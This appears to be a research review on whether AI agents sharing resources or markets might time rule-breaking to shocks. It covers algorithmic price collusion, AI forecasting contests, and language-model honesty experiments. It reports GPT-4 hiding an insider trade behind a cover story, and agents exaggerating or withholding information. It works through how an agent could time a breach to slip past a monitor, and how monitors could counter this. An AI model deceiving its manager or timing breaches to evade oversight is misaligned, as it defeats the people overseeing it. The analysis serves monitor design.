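Ye tested whether learning programs develop such patterns on their own. Two Q-learning programs, of the same general type that Calvano and colleagues used, sold an identical product that cost nothing to make. Demand was high or low with equal probability. In each period, each program received the current demand and both prices from the previous period, then chose one of 11 prices between 0 and 5. A monopolist would have charged 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. Ye ran 1,000 sessions at each of 40 discount factors, and sessions took more than two million periods on average to settle.

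In theory, sellers in this market can charge the full monopoly price in both states when the discount factor δ is above about 0.595, and the boom price drops below the slump price only when δ is under 0.583. But when δ was 0.96, the programs most often (in 49% of sessions) settled on a single price that both charged in both states. It averaged 2.66 and earned them 81% of the greatest possible profit. In another 28% of sessions they charged more in booms, as they should in theory.

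Ye attributes the rigid prices to the programs' memory. Each program remembered the last pair of prices but not the demand at the time. One period later, it therefore couldn't distinguish a price of 3 set in a boom from a price of 3 set in a slump, and a single price for every state was the simplest arrangement to learn. When Ye let the programs remember the last demand as well, they charged more in booms in 57% of sessions. Logs of agents' behaviour could have a similar problem, since an action is hard to judge afterwards if the log omits the conditions in which the agent took it.

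A credible threat of punishment sustained the rigid price. When Ye forced one program to undercut it by 0.5, both programs dropped to very low prices for several periods, then jumped back to the old price. Undercutting in a slump left the program with, on average, 81% of what it would otherwise have earned, compared with 91% in a boom. Undercutting was profitable 17% of the time in slumps and 31% of the time in booms. These patient programs sustained their agreement in both states, but it was harder to sustain in a boom, as Rotemberg and Saloner's argument implies.

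Less patient programs often charged less in booms than in slumps. At a discount factor of 0.76, the most common pattern, again in 49% of sessions, was an average price of 2.11 in slumps and only 1.05 in booms. This pattern earned 40% of the greatest possible profit, still well above what the programs earned when they settled on a rigid price, which averaged only 0.67 at this discount factor. Low boom prices were most common at discount factors between roughly 0.70 and 0.85, where in theory sellers could have kept the full monopoly price in every state. The programs evidently needed much more patience than ideal players to do so.

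These lower boom prices match Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction better than the mechanism does, because it is less clear that threats sustained them. When Ye forced a program to undercut the boom prices, it profited from doing so about 55% of the time. The programs often charged 0.5 in booms anyway, so a price of 0.5 was a weak punishment. Ye suggests that the pattern survived because the programs returned to it quickly after any disturbance and so had little chance to learn that cheating was profitable.

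### When only one seller sees demand

In the tests so far, the sellers had the same information. In a further test, Ye showed demand to only one of them. Both still had access to every past price. The table shows each seller's average profit per period under the most common pricing pattern in each condition.

| Who sees demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
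| One seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |

The difference in knowledge hardly affected the patient programs. They charged a constant price either way, so the informed seller rarely did anything that its rival could misinterpret.

For the less patient programs, profits were 43% lower when only one of them saw demand than when both did, and 47% lower than when neither did. The informed seller earned no more than the uninformed one, so its private information did not help it and may have hurt it. The pattern of lower prices in booms also disappeared, and both programs usually settled on one low price.

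Ye attributes the collapse to a misunderstanding. The informed seller has good reason to charge less in a boom, because the temptation to undercut would make a high price unsustainable. Its rival sees the lower price but not the boom, so it treats the cut as cheating and retaliates with low prices, which it keeps up in slumps as well. The informed seller eventually learns to stop adjusting its price to demand.

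On that account the price cut was legitimate adaptation, and the retaliation was a false alarm. The first row of the table supports calling the cut legitimate, because when both sellers could see demand, the most common arrangement was for both to charge less in booms. The uninformed seller punished a price cut that it would have made too if it had known the state of demand. It already saw every price the informed seller set, so observing those actions more closely would not have helped.

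But the misunderstanding is Ye's interpretation of the final prices and profits. Ye doesn't report how often the uninformed seller retaliated, or what it was retaliating against. Some of the retaliation may have been a response to real cheating, because the informed seller could see exactly when undercutting would be most profitable, and Ye's own account of how boom prices fall begins with one program learning to undercut in booms. Researchers could learn more by taking a pair of programs partway through training, forcing the informed one to cut its price in a boom by the amount that two informed sellers would accept, and recording how the other responds.

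Whichever explanation is right, both sellers would have been better off if both had seen demand, with profits about 76% higher. Ye's programs could not communicate, but a real seller in this position could tell its rival that demand was high, if the rival had some way to verify it.

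## Whether AI agents foresee shocks better than their monitors

An agent that times a breach to a shock has to know when the shock is coming, and this knowledge is most useful if its monitor lacks it. Firms that trade or run networks have little reason to publish their forecasts, so it is hard to observe directly whether AI agents have this advantage. Public forecasting contests provide indirect evidence by comparing AI systems with people on the same kinds of questions.

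### AI systems and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates the rest from databases of such things as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

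Each forecast is a probability, and its Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index on which, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The index is roughly 100 minus the size of a typical miss in percentage points.

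Superforecasters kept a clear lead over AI systems until the spring of 2026. In April, their Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system (lower is better), according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap this large would be quite likely even if the two were equally accurate. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity.

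The remaining gap is small. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month, with an index of 69.3. Lightning Rod, a forecasting company, reported that its model came fourth with 67.7. These scores correspond to typical misses of about 31 and 32 percentage points. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters last took part in ForecastBench in 2024. ForecastBench therefore has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions, such as those on weather and financial data, reward access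 to data more than judgement. That is a fair complaint about a test of judgement, but it matters less here because an agent can use data or judgement equally well to time a breach.

AI systems have also beaten people in live competition. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times, entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest scored the most points, so reacting quickly to news helped. The human entrants may not have been the world's best forecasters, though. In February, Metaculus (2026), the platform that runs the cup, had reported that its selected Pro Forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

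The safest reading of the two contests is that they show rough parity. A human monitor without software can no longer assume they are the better forecaster, at least on questions of this kind.

### From contest questions to sudden shocks

Contests only cover events that somebody thought to ask about in advance. They can also last much longer than a shock. The cup ran for four months, while the flash crash of 2010 was over in minutes.

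Contest scores are a poor guide to skill at predicting rare events. Suppose a power network fails suddenly in 2 weeks out of 100. A forecaster who answers 2% every week has an average Brier score of 0.0196, or an index of 86 before any adjustment for difficulty, without knowing which weeks will be bad. A forecaster who knew exactly which weeks would be bad would score 0. An agent waiting for cover needs the second forecaster's skill, but the difference between the two scores is no larger than the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on market questions in April.

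An agent planning a breach also needs to predict how its monitor would respond. This requires a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

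The contests may understate what an agent can do, because contestants work mostly from information that others can also get, whereas an agent that runs part of a network has its own readings from inside it. Results on general questions, good or poor, therefore can't establish whether an agent will foresee a shock in a particular market.

### What foresight is worth

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of defections in calm periods and 20% during shocks, and shocks fill 10% of periods. If an agent defects at a random time, the monitor catches it 74% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). If the agent waits until it predicts a shock, and 70% of its predictions are correct, the monitor catches it 38% of the time (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%).

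| Share of predicted shocks that arrive | Chance that the monitor catches the breach |
|---|---|
| 10% (no foresight) | 74% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 20% |

The left-hand column is a demanding measure of accuracy. If shocks occur in 10% of periods, a model that never predicted one would be right 90% of the time but useless to the agent. Suppose instead that a model foresaw 90% of shocks but also predicted one in 10% of calm periods. Over 100 periods it would give nine correct warnings and nine false ones, so half its warnings would be correct and it would belong in the 50% row.

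Whether a timed breach is profitable depends on the sizes of the gain and the punishment. At the reservoir, a farm gained 2 from a breach in ordinary weather and 6 in a heatwave, and lost 18 if it was punished. If 70% of predicted heatwaves arrive, a farm's agent would expect to gain 4.8 from a timed breach and lose 6.8 to punishment, so the threat of punishment still deters it. The breach becomes profitable when more than about 84% of predicted heatwaves arrive.

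An agent that can recognise a shock as it begins and act at once doesn't need a forecast, and it already falls in the table's last row. Forecasting skill matters when the breach takes time to prepare, or when the agent must commit before it can see conditions, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did when they set their output.

### Skill and access

Monitors can buy forecasting skill too, and the price is falling. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

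Suppose the agent's model predicts a shock in one period in ten, and 70% of the predicted shocks occur. The monitor can afford to inspect one period in ten, and an inspection catches a breach 80% of the time, whether or not there is a shock. If the monitor inspects at random, it catches 42% of breaches timed to predicted shocks. If the monitor runs the same model on the same data, it can inspect whenever a shock is predicted and catch 80% of these breaches at the same cost. The agent could breach in other periods instead, but shocks are rare in those periods, and the monitor catches 78% of breaches there without inspecting.

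An equally good forecast closes the gap in this example because the monitor can move its inspections. A monitor that can only read the meters gains almost nothing from knowing that Thursday will be hot, since Thursday's readings will be ambiguous anyway.

The monitor may also run the same model without the agent's data. If the monitor's predictions then pick out only half of the periods that the agent's do, it catches 59% of timed breaches instead of 80%, even if both sets of predictions are equally accurate overall. Forecasting companies already compete over such data. Mantic, a British startup, gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets that publicly available models can't easily access.

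How much private data matters depends on what is already public. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench's entrants with the prediction-market prices they were given with the questions. Of the 527 forecasters the contest had tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price on market questions, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a forecasting firm, also concludes that leading models contributed almost nothing beyond the price over 25 rounds of the contest.

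Betting records suggest the opposite. FutureSearch increased a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by 6% in about three months, and a developer at another startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. However, startups like to publicize their good results, and with enough people betting, some will do very well by luck. So where a busy market exists, a monitor that reads the price probably has most of the information the agent's model could provide. But there is no market for the moisture in one farm's soil, and there the agent's own sensors could give it a large advantage.

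Two equally skilled forecasters can also differ in speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take its author, who works with Preseen, a week. A monitor with the same software as the agent gets its forecast just as quickly. But if a person then has to approve each inspection, the agent may finish defecting before an inspector arrives. A monitor in a fast market therefore also needs permission to act on its forecasts.

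Finally, an agent knows its own plans better than a monitor does. If it is about to sell a large holding, it knows something about tomorrow's price that isn't in any public data. A monitor running the same model could at best estimate what the agent will do, and the estimate could be wrong if the agent has different instructions or memories from the monitor's copy. The agent's advantage grows with its power to move the market, and an agent with enough power could cause the shock itself.

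### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the British financial system as a whole. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), it warned that trading models with more autonomy might learn that they profit more during stress events, and might then act to make such events more likely.

The Bank suggests that models could do this by exploiting weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. For example, firms that trade with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall. A model that had bet on a fall could sell enough to force the first of these firms to sell, and their sales would push the price down further. Those firms would be selling for honest reasons, so the model would have the cover of a shock without needing to forecast one. The Bank adds that harmful behaviour such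 as market manipulation might emerge without the model's human manager intending or knowing about it.

The concern predates the 2025 report, which draws on a speech by committee member Jonathan Hall. The speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), discussed how AI models could endanger financial stability. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) summarises one of its themes as the collusion or destabilising behaviour that could result from pursuing profit without constraint. Hall returned to the subject in November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (the ease with which traders can buy and sell).

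The warning rests on reasoning about incentives. In 2025 the Bank gave no example of a model that had caused a stress event, and it noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. A year later its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a risk to the whole system, though she expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

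Firms have since handed more decisions to agents, but few have given them broad autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 whose detailed findings rest on 105 responses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of these respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The summary of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It links these incidents to cyber and operational risks, which differ from the risk of a model learning to cause a crash.

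Even if a model did cause a crash, investigators could struggle to prove it. Agents trained on similar data may all sell at the same moment even if none of them seeks a crash, and the Bank also worries about this kind of herding. Simulations could separate the two explanations. The Bank is running Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements to study AI agents acting as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Researchers could give one agent a holding that gains from a crash in half of the runs and a holding that loses from one in the other half, keeping everything else the same. Herding alone would produce crashes about equally often in both halves. If crashes were more common when the agent stood to gain, and its own trades tended to start them, the Bank would have its first direct evidence for the warning.

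## What language models say when only they know the facts

An agent that cannot foresee a shock may still gain from one by exaggerating its effects. During a heatwave, a farm's agent can report that its soil is drier than it is and ask for extra water from the reservoir. A monitor without its own soil readings has to decide how much of the report to believe. The risk to the agreement depends on what AI agents say when only they know the facts.

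### How much an unchecked report can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of advice from someone with a stake in the decision. The adviser can send any message without penalty and nobody can verify it, so economists call it *cheap talk*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version that fits the reservoir well.

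In that version, the state is a farm's need for extra water, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The farm's agent knows the need and sends a message to the reservoir's manager, who then decides how much to grant. The manager wants the grant to equal the need, while the agent wants it to equal the need plus a fixed amount b, its *bias*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wanted.

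With a bias of 0.05, an agent with a need of 0.40 would report 0.45 if the manager believed every number. A manager who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the agent would report 0.50. The manager would then have to subtract more, and so on, so exact numbers never become credible.

Vaguer reports can be credible. If the agent can only call its need low, medium or high, and the manager grants the middle of the range, a small exaggeration is no longer possible. The agent would have to jump to a much larger grant, which may be more than it wants. The ranges hold up if an agent whose need t lies exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the grants on either side, a₁ and a₂:

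t + b = (a₁ + a₂)/2

Since each grant is the middle of its range, this condition makes each range 4b, or 0.2 here, longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length L, then L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, so L is about 0.13.

| Report | Need | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An agent with a need of 0.40 prefers a grant of 0.45. It would receive 0.30 for reporting "medium" and 0.73 for reporting "high". Since 0.30 is closer to 0.45, it truthfully reports "medium". There can't be a fourth range, because the differences in length alone would add up to 1.2, more than the full range of 1.

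The top range is four times as wide as the bottom one, so the manager learns least about the farms that claim to be in the most trouble. A shock can make the reports even less informative. If the heat makes extra water so valuable that the bias rises to 0.12, only two ranges remain, with the boundary at 0.26. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the manager learns nothing from the reports.

This hurts the agent too. With three ranges its average loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the manager could see the need directly. Even a farm that always wants a little too much would therefore gain from a soil sensor that the manager trusted. Three ranges are the best the two sides can do, and they can also do worse. If the manager ignores every report, the agent has no reason to make its reports informative, and the manager is then right to ignore them.

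### Eight models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the agent's role. Four of them, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model was given the state, its own bias and both sides' payoffs, and then sent one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some told it that honest communication was important. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from later variations. In place of a manager, they used a statistical procedure that learned from one part of the messages how they related to the true state, and then estimated the state from the rest.

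The models usually reported a specific number, the state plus the bias, rather than a range. When the bias was zero, every model gave the exact state. When it was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of the state plus 0.01. That figure covers all three kinds of prompt, so at this bias the models exaggerated even when the prompt stressed honesty.

The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. A score of 1 means a message correctly identifies which of 20 equal bands the state is in, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The models' average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

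| Bias | Ranges in theory | Score in theory | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than the theory allows. Cai and Wang found in 2006 that people playing the game in a laboratory also reveal more than they should in theory. Telling the models to maximise payoff made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

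The models reported the need plus the bias. A manager who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the need, so the exaggeration gains the agent nothing. But a manager who believes every number gives the agent exactly what it wants, so this is the best message to send such a manager.

A heatwave could also mislead a manager who subtracts the usual bias from agents' reports. If the manager had learned to subtract 0.05 in ordinary weather, but the bias rose to 0.12 and the reports rose with it, the manager would grant 0.07 too much. Farms with different biases pose a similar problem, because a report of 0.48 could come from a need of 0.40 and a bias of 0.08, or from a need of 0.47 and a bias of 0.01.

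### Vagueness on request

The models might have stated numbers because they couldn't work out the ranges. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

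A model could still give a correct answer from memory, since the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data. The researchers therefore also asked for two more ranges than can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true ranges instead in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests it was calculating. No other model did this more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 accepted the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it is unclear whether it had calculated anything earlier.

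Speaking in ranges would not have helped the models. The statistical procedure removed any constant exaggeration, so a model that revealed everything lost only the square of its bias, or 0.014 at a bias of 0.12. With the two ranges that the theory allows at that bias, it would have lost 0.050. Telling the models the number of ranges raised their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can be strategically vague but showed no inclination to be, in a setting where it would not have helped them. They add that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness does help, and propose testing that next.

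The test is also much simpler than a real request for help, with one number, one message, no later rounds and an explicit bias in the prompt. A farm's agent would have to work out how much its owner gains from extra water, and it could support its claim with reasons, readings and appeals to the weather.

The researchers also made an error that anyone who uses a program to monitor agents' reports could repeat. Their first program took the first number in each message as the agent's claim, so it read "Interval 7" as 7. As a result, GPT-5.5 appeared to distinguish only two ranges in a condition where it had stated the theory's seven ranges to six decimal places in 80% of its messages. The program's own checks missed the error, which the researchers found by comparing the text of the messages directly with the correct ranges.

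### Rules under which honesty pays

A manager who cannot check reports may be able to use rules that change what agents gain from false ones. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested such rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models acted for five job seekers, students or parents, and submitted a ranked list of five employers, schools or nurseries for each. A fixed procedure then matched the two sides. Such a procedure is *strategy-proof* if nobody can do better by submitting a false list. Every agent knew the procedure and everyone's true preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible.

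The researchers compared the models with people under two of the procedures. In earlier experiments by Cerrone and colleagues, 45% to 55% of people submitted honest lists under a strategy-proof procedure called deferred acceptance. Under a modified version that sometimes rewards false lists, 65% to 70% did. The models were substantially more honest than people under both procedures.

The incentives did not fully explain the models' honesty, however. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof procedure, in effect lets applicants swap the places for which they have priority. Of the two, only the modified version of deferred acceptance can reward a false list, yet the models did not always submit more honest lists under top trading cycles.

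Some of the false lists must have been mistakes. When every applicant is honest, top trading cycles always gives an efficient match, in which no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some versions of the job market, fewer than half of the matches were efficient, so in most trials of those versions at least one of the five agents must have submitted a false list, even though it could not gain by doing so. Under a simpler strategy-proof procedure, in which applicants choose in a random order, at least 99% of matches were efficient in every version. Agents may need to see easily that honesty is their best choice, even when this can be proved. At the reservoir, a clearer rule might prevent more false reports of hardship than a harsher penalty.

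### Withholding and lying in a market

An agent can also mislead others by saying nothing. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied groups of three agents trading a security that would pay either 1 or 0. Each agent held part of the information that determined the payment, and together they held all of it. In about half of the markets, the agents could post public comments. Each agent also wrote private notes that only it would see in later rounds. Another language model then judged whether each public comment revealed the agent's information, withheld it or stated the opposite.

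Galanis ran 3,500 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, so the agents routinely kept some of their reasoning to themselves. Galanis prompted the agents either to maximise their profit over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect others' beliefs, or to consider only the current round. The choice of prompt made no detectable difference to how truthful the comments were.

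In about half of the markets, the prompt summarised the results of earlier markets, including the finding that public comments had no effect on the accuracy of prices. The odds of a less truthful comment were about 2.4 times as high in these markets as in the others. They were also about four times as high in the most complicated markets as in the easiest. Galanis's scale places withholding between truth and lying, so these increases may consist largely of withholding rather than lying.

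An agent loses nothing by honestly revealing its information once it has made its last trade, so a strategic agent should keep quiet until then. The agents knew whether their market would last three, six or nine rounds. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where the agent that spoke in round 6 still had another trade to make. The agents that traded first and second were little or no more open at their own last trade. Galanis concludes that the agents were responding to familiar round numbers instead of reasoning backwards from the end.

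Agents that misjudge when they can be honest without losing anything by it would probably also misjudge when they can safely break an agreement. But the results on comments come from the January models, and stronger models may plan better. In April, Galanis tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the trading task. Their prices were correct more often in the three easier kinds of market, but not in the hardest, where traders had to draw the most complicated inferences from one another's trades.

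### A trade and its explanation

No agent in these tests broke a rule and then blamed conditions. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues described such a case in 2023. They had GPT-4 manage a portfolio in a simulated company that was under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it bought the shares anyway. In its reports to its manager, it usually left out the tip and attributed the purchase to market conditions.

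The manager could have seen the trade and perhaps confirmed what the model said about the market. Verifying the state of the market would not have exposed the breach, because an explanation can be accurate in every detail and still conceal the real reason for a trade. The manager would have needed to know what information the model had received before it traded.

The experiment shows that a language model can produce such a cover story without anyone telling it to deceive. The researchers designed the situation to create temptation and pressure, so the result doesn't indicate how often agents do this in ordinary use. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its behaviour is poor evidence about current models.

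### Drawing lots among the needy

*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) shows why it can be better for a manager who expects exaggeration to leave part of the decision to chance than to give the extra water to whichever farm claims the greatest need. A manager might favor the greatest claim on the assumption that all farms exaggerate about equally. In Li and Qiu's model, unlike Crawford and Sobel's, exaggerating has a downside for whoever does it, such as the effort of preparing misleading paperwork, and the downside grows with the size of the exaggeration.

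In one example, two agents compete for one item, which goes to the agent with the highest claim. High need is more common than low need, and the chance that a rival's need is below θ is θ². Each 0.1 that an agent adds to its claim reduces its payoff by a tenth of the item's value. If both agents are honest, an agent with a need of 0.8 wins 64% of the time. Claiming 0.9 would raise that to 81%, and the gain of 17 percentage points is more than the 10 points needed to make exaggerating worthwhile. An agent with a need of 0.3 has no reason to exaggerate by the same amount, because its chance would rise by only 7 points, from 9% to 16%.

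Agents with a need above 0.5 therefore exaggerate, and those with the greatest need exaggerate most to stay ahead of the others. This does not fool the manager or change the order of the claims, so the neediest agent still wins. But by the model's formulas, the two agents together waste about 15% of the item's value on average.

A lottery can remove this waste. If adding 0.1 to a claim never raises the chance of winning by more than 0.1, agents gain nothing by exaggerating. In the example, the manager can do this by strictly ranking claims below about 0.22 and using a weighted lottery above that. An agent with a need of 0.5 then wins 33% of the time, and one with the greatest possible need wins 83%.

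| Rule | Average need of the winner | Value wasted on exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Highest claim wins | 0.80 | 15% |
| Lottery weighted by claims | 0.78 | None |
| Lottery that ignores claims | 0.67 | None |

The weighted lottery gives up very little, because when it picks a less needy agent, that agent is usually almost as needy as the one passed over. How much of the range of needs the lottery should cover depends on how much the manager minds the waste. A manager who cared only about helping the neediest would keep the strict ranking. Li and Qiu prove that any other manager does best, within any range of needs, by either completely removing the reason to exaggerate or ranking the claims strictly and accepting the waste.

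When there are many farms and enough water for a fixed share of them, the best rule uses the lottery only for farms near the cutoff. Farms in the greatest need get water without having to exaggerate, and those in the least need get none. The farms in between are the most tempted to exaggerate, because without the lottery a slightly larger claim could decide whether they get water.

These results are purely theoretical, and they depend on how much effort it takes to exaggerate. A language model can write a persuasive account of a dying crop with almost no effort. As exaggeration gets easier, the chance of getting water has to depend less on the claim, and when exaggeration takes no effort, the manager can only use the lottery that ignores claims. The manager can discourage exaggeration again by checking some of the claims and penalising the false ones.

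## Language-model agents sharing a resource as conditions change

An agent that wants extra water can take more when conditions worsen, without claiming hardship, and leave the monitor to guess why. Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated fisheries, pastures and energy stores, where the researchers can record every action. The agents often take too much, especially when the resource is scarce, but it is much less clear whether any of them do so because scarcity hides the overuse.

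### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much of this work uses. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the lake starts full, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A group survives if it is still fishing after 12 months, and the survival rate is the share of runs in which the group survives.

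Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean river water. GPT-4o did best across all three, surviving 53.3% of its runs. Most models never survived a run, and several exhausted the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues traced the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of large harvests. Groups lasted longer when the prompt made agents consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

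Some newer models manage the lake easily. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) found that groups of four agents using GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini survived every run without overfishing, as long as no agent was instructed to misbehave.

In GovSim, the lake's capacity never changes, so a falling stock is always caused by the group's own fishing. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compares a lake whose capacity stayed at 100 with one whose capacity fell to 65. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round. An agent could save any surplus, but dropped out for good if it ran short and had no savings. The smaller lake had a sustainable catch of 32.5 units, and the group needed 35.

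Rehm ran eight models five times in each version. With the shrinking lake, the share of runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved was 5%, compared with 52.5% when capacity stayed the same. Rehm's measure of overfishing was 59.8% instead of 20.8%. (These figures are for groups that could not write rules for themselves.)

When conditions worsened, the agents took more than the lake could replace, but need could explain much of the excess. Once the lake had shrunk, the sustainable catch was 6.5 units per agent, which was less than each needed to survive. The group's best chance was to catch more than it needed while the lake was full and save the surplus. A monitor with a baseline of 7 units would have wrongly flagged this precaution as greed.

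### Contributions that barely respond to risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the state at all. In the game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, and everyone then sees who contributed what. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

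A player who pays an equal share, 2 units a round, keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group than paying nothing only when p is above one half.

Groups of six copies of the same model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0% to 100%. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level above zero, with almost no difference between low and high risk. Grok 4.20 paid much more than its share. Four models also paid when the risk was zero, so the money protected nothing. Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

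Huynh and colleagues then reworded the prompt in neutral terms and told each player that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average amount each player paid over a game.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
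| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The new prompt stopped most of the pointless payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

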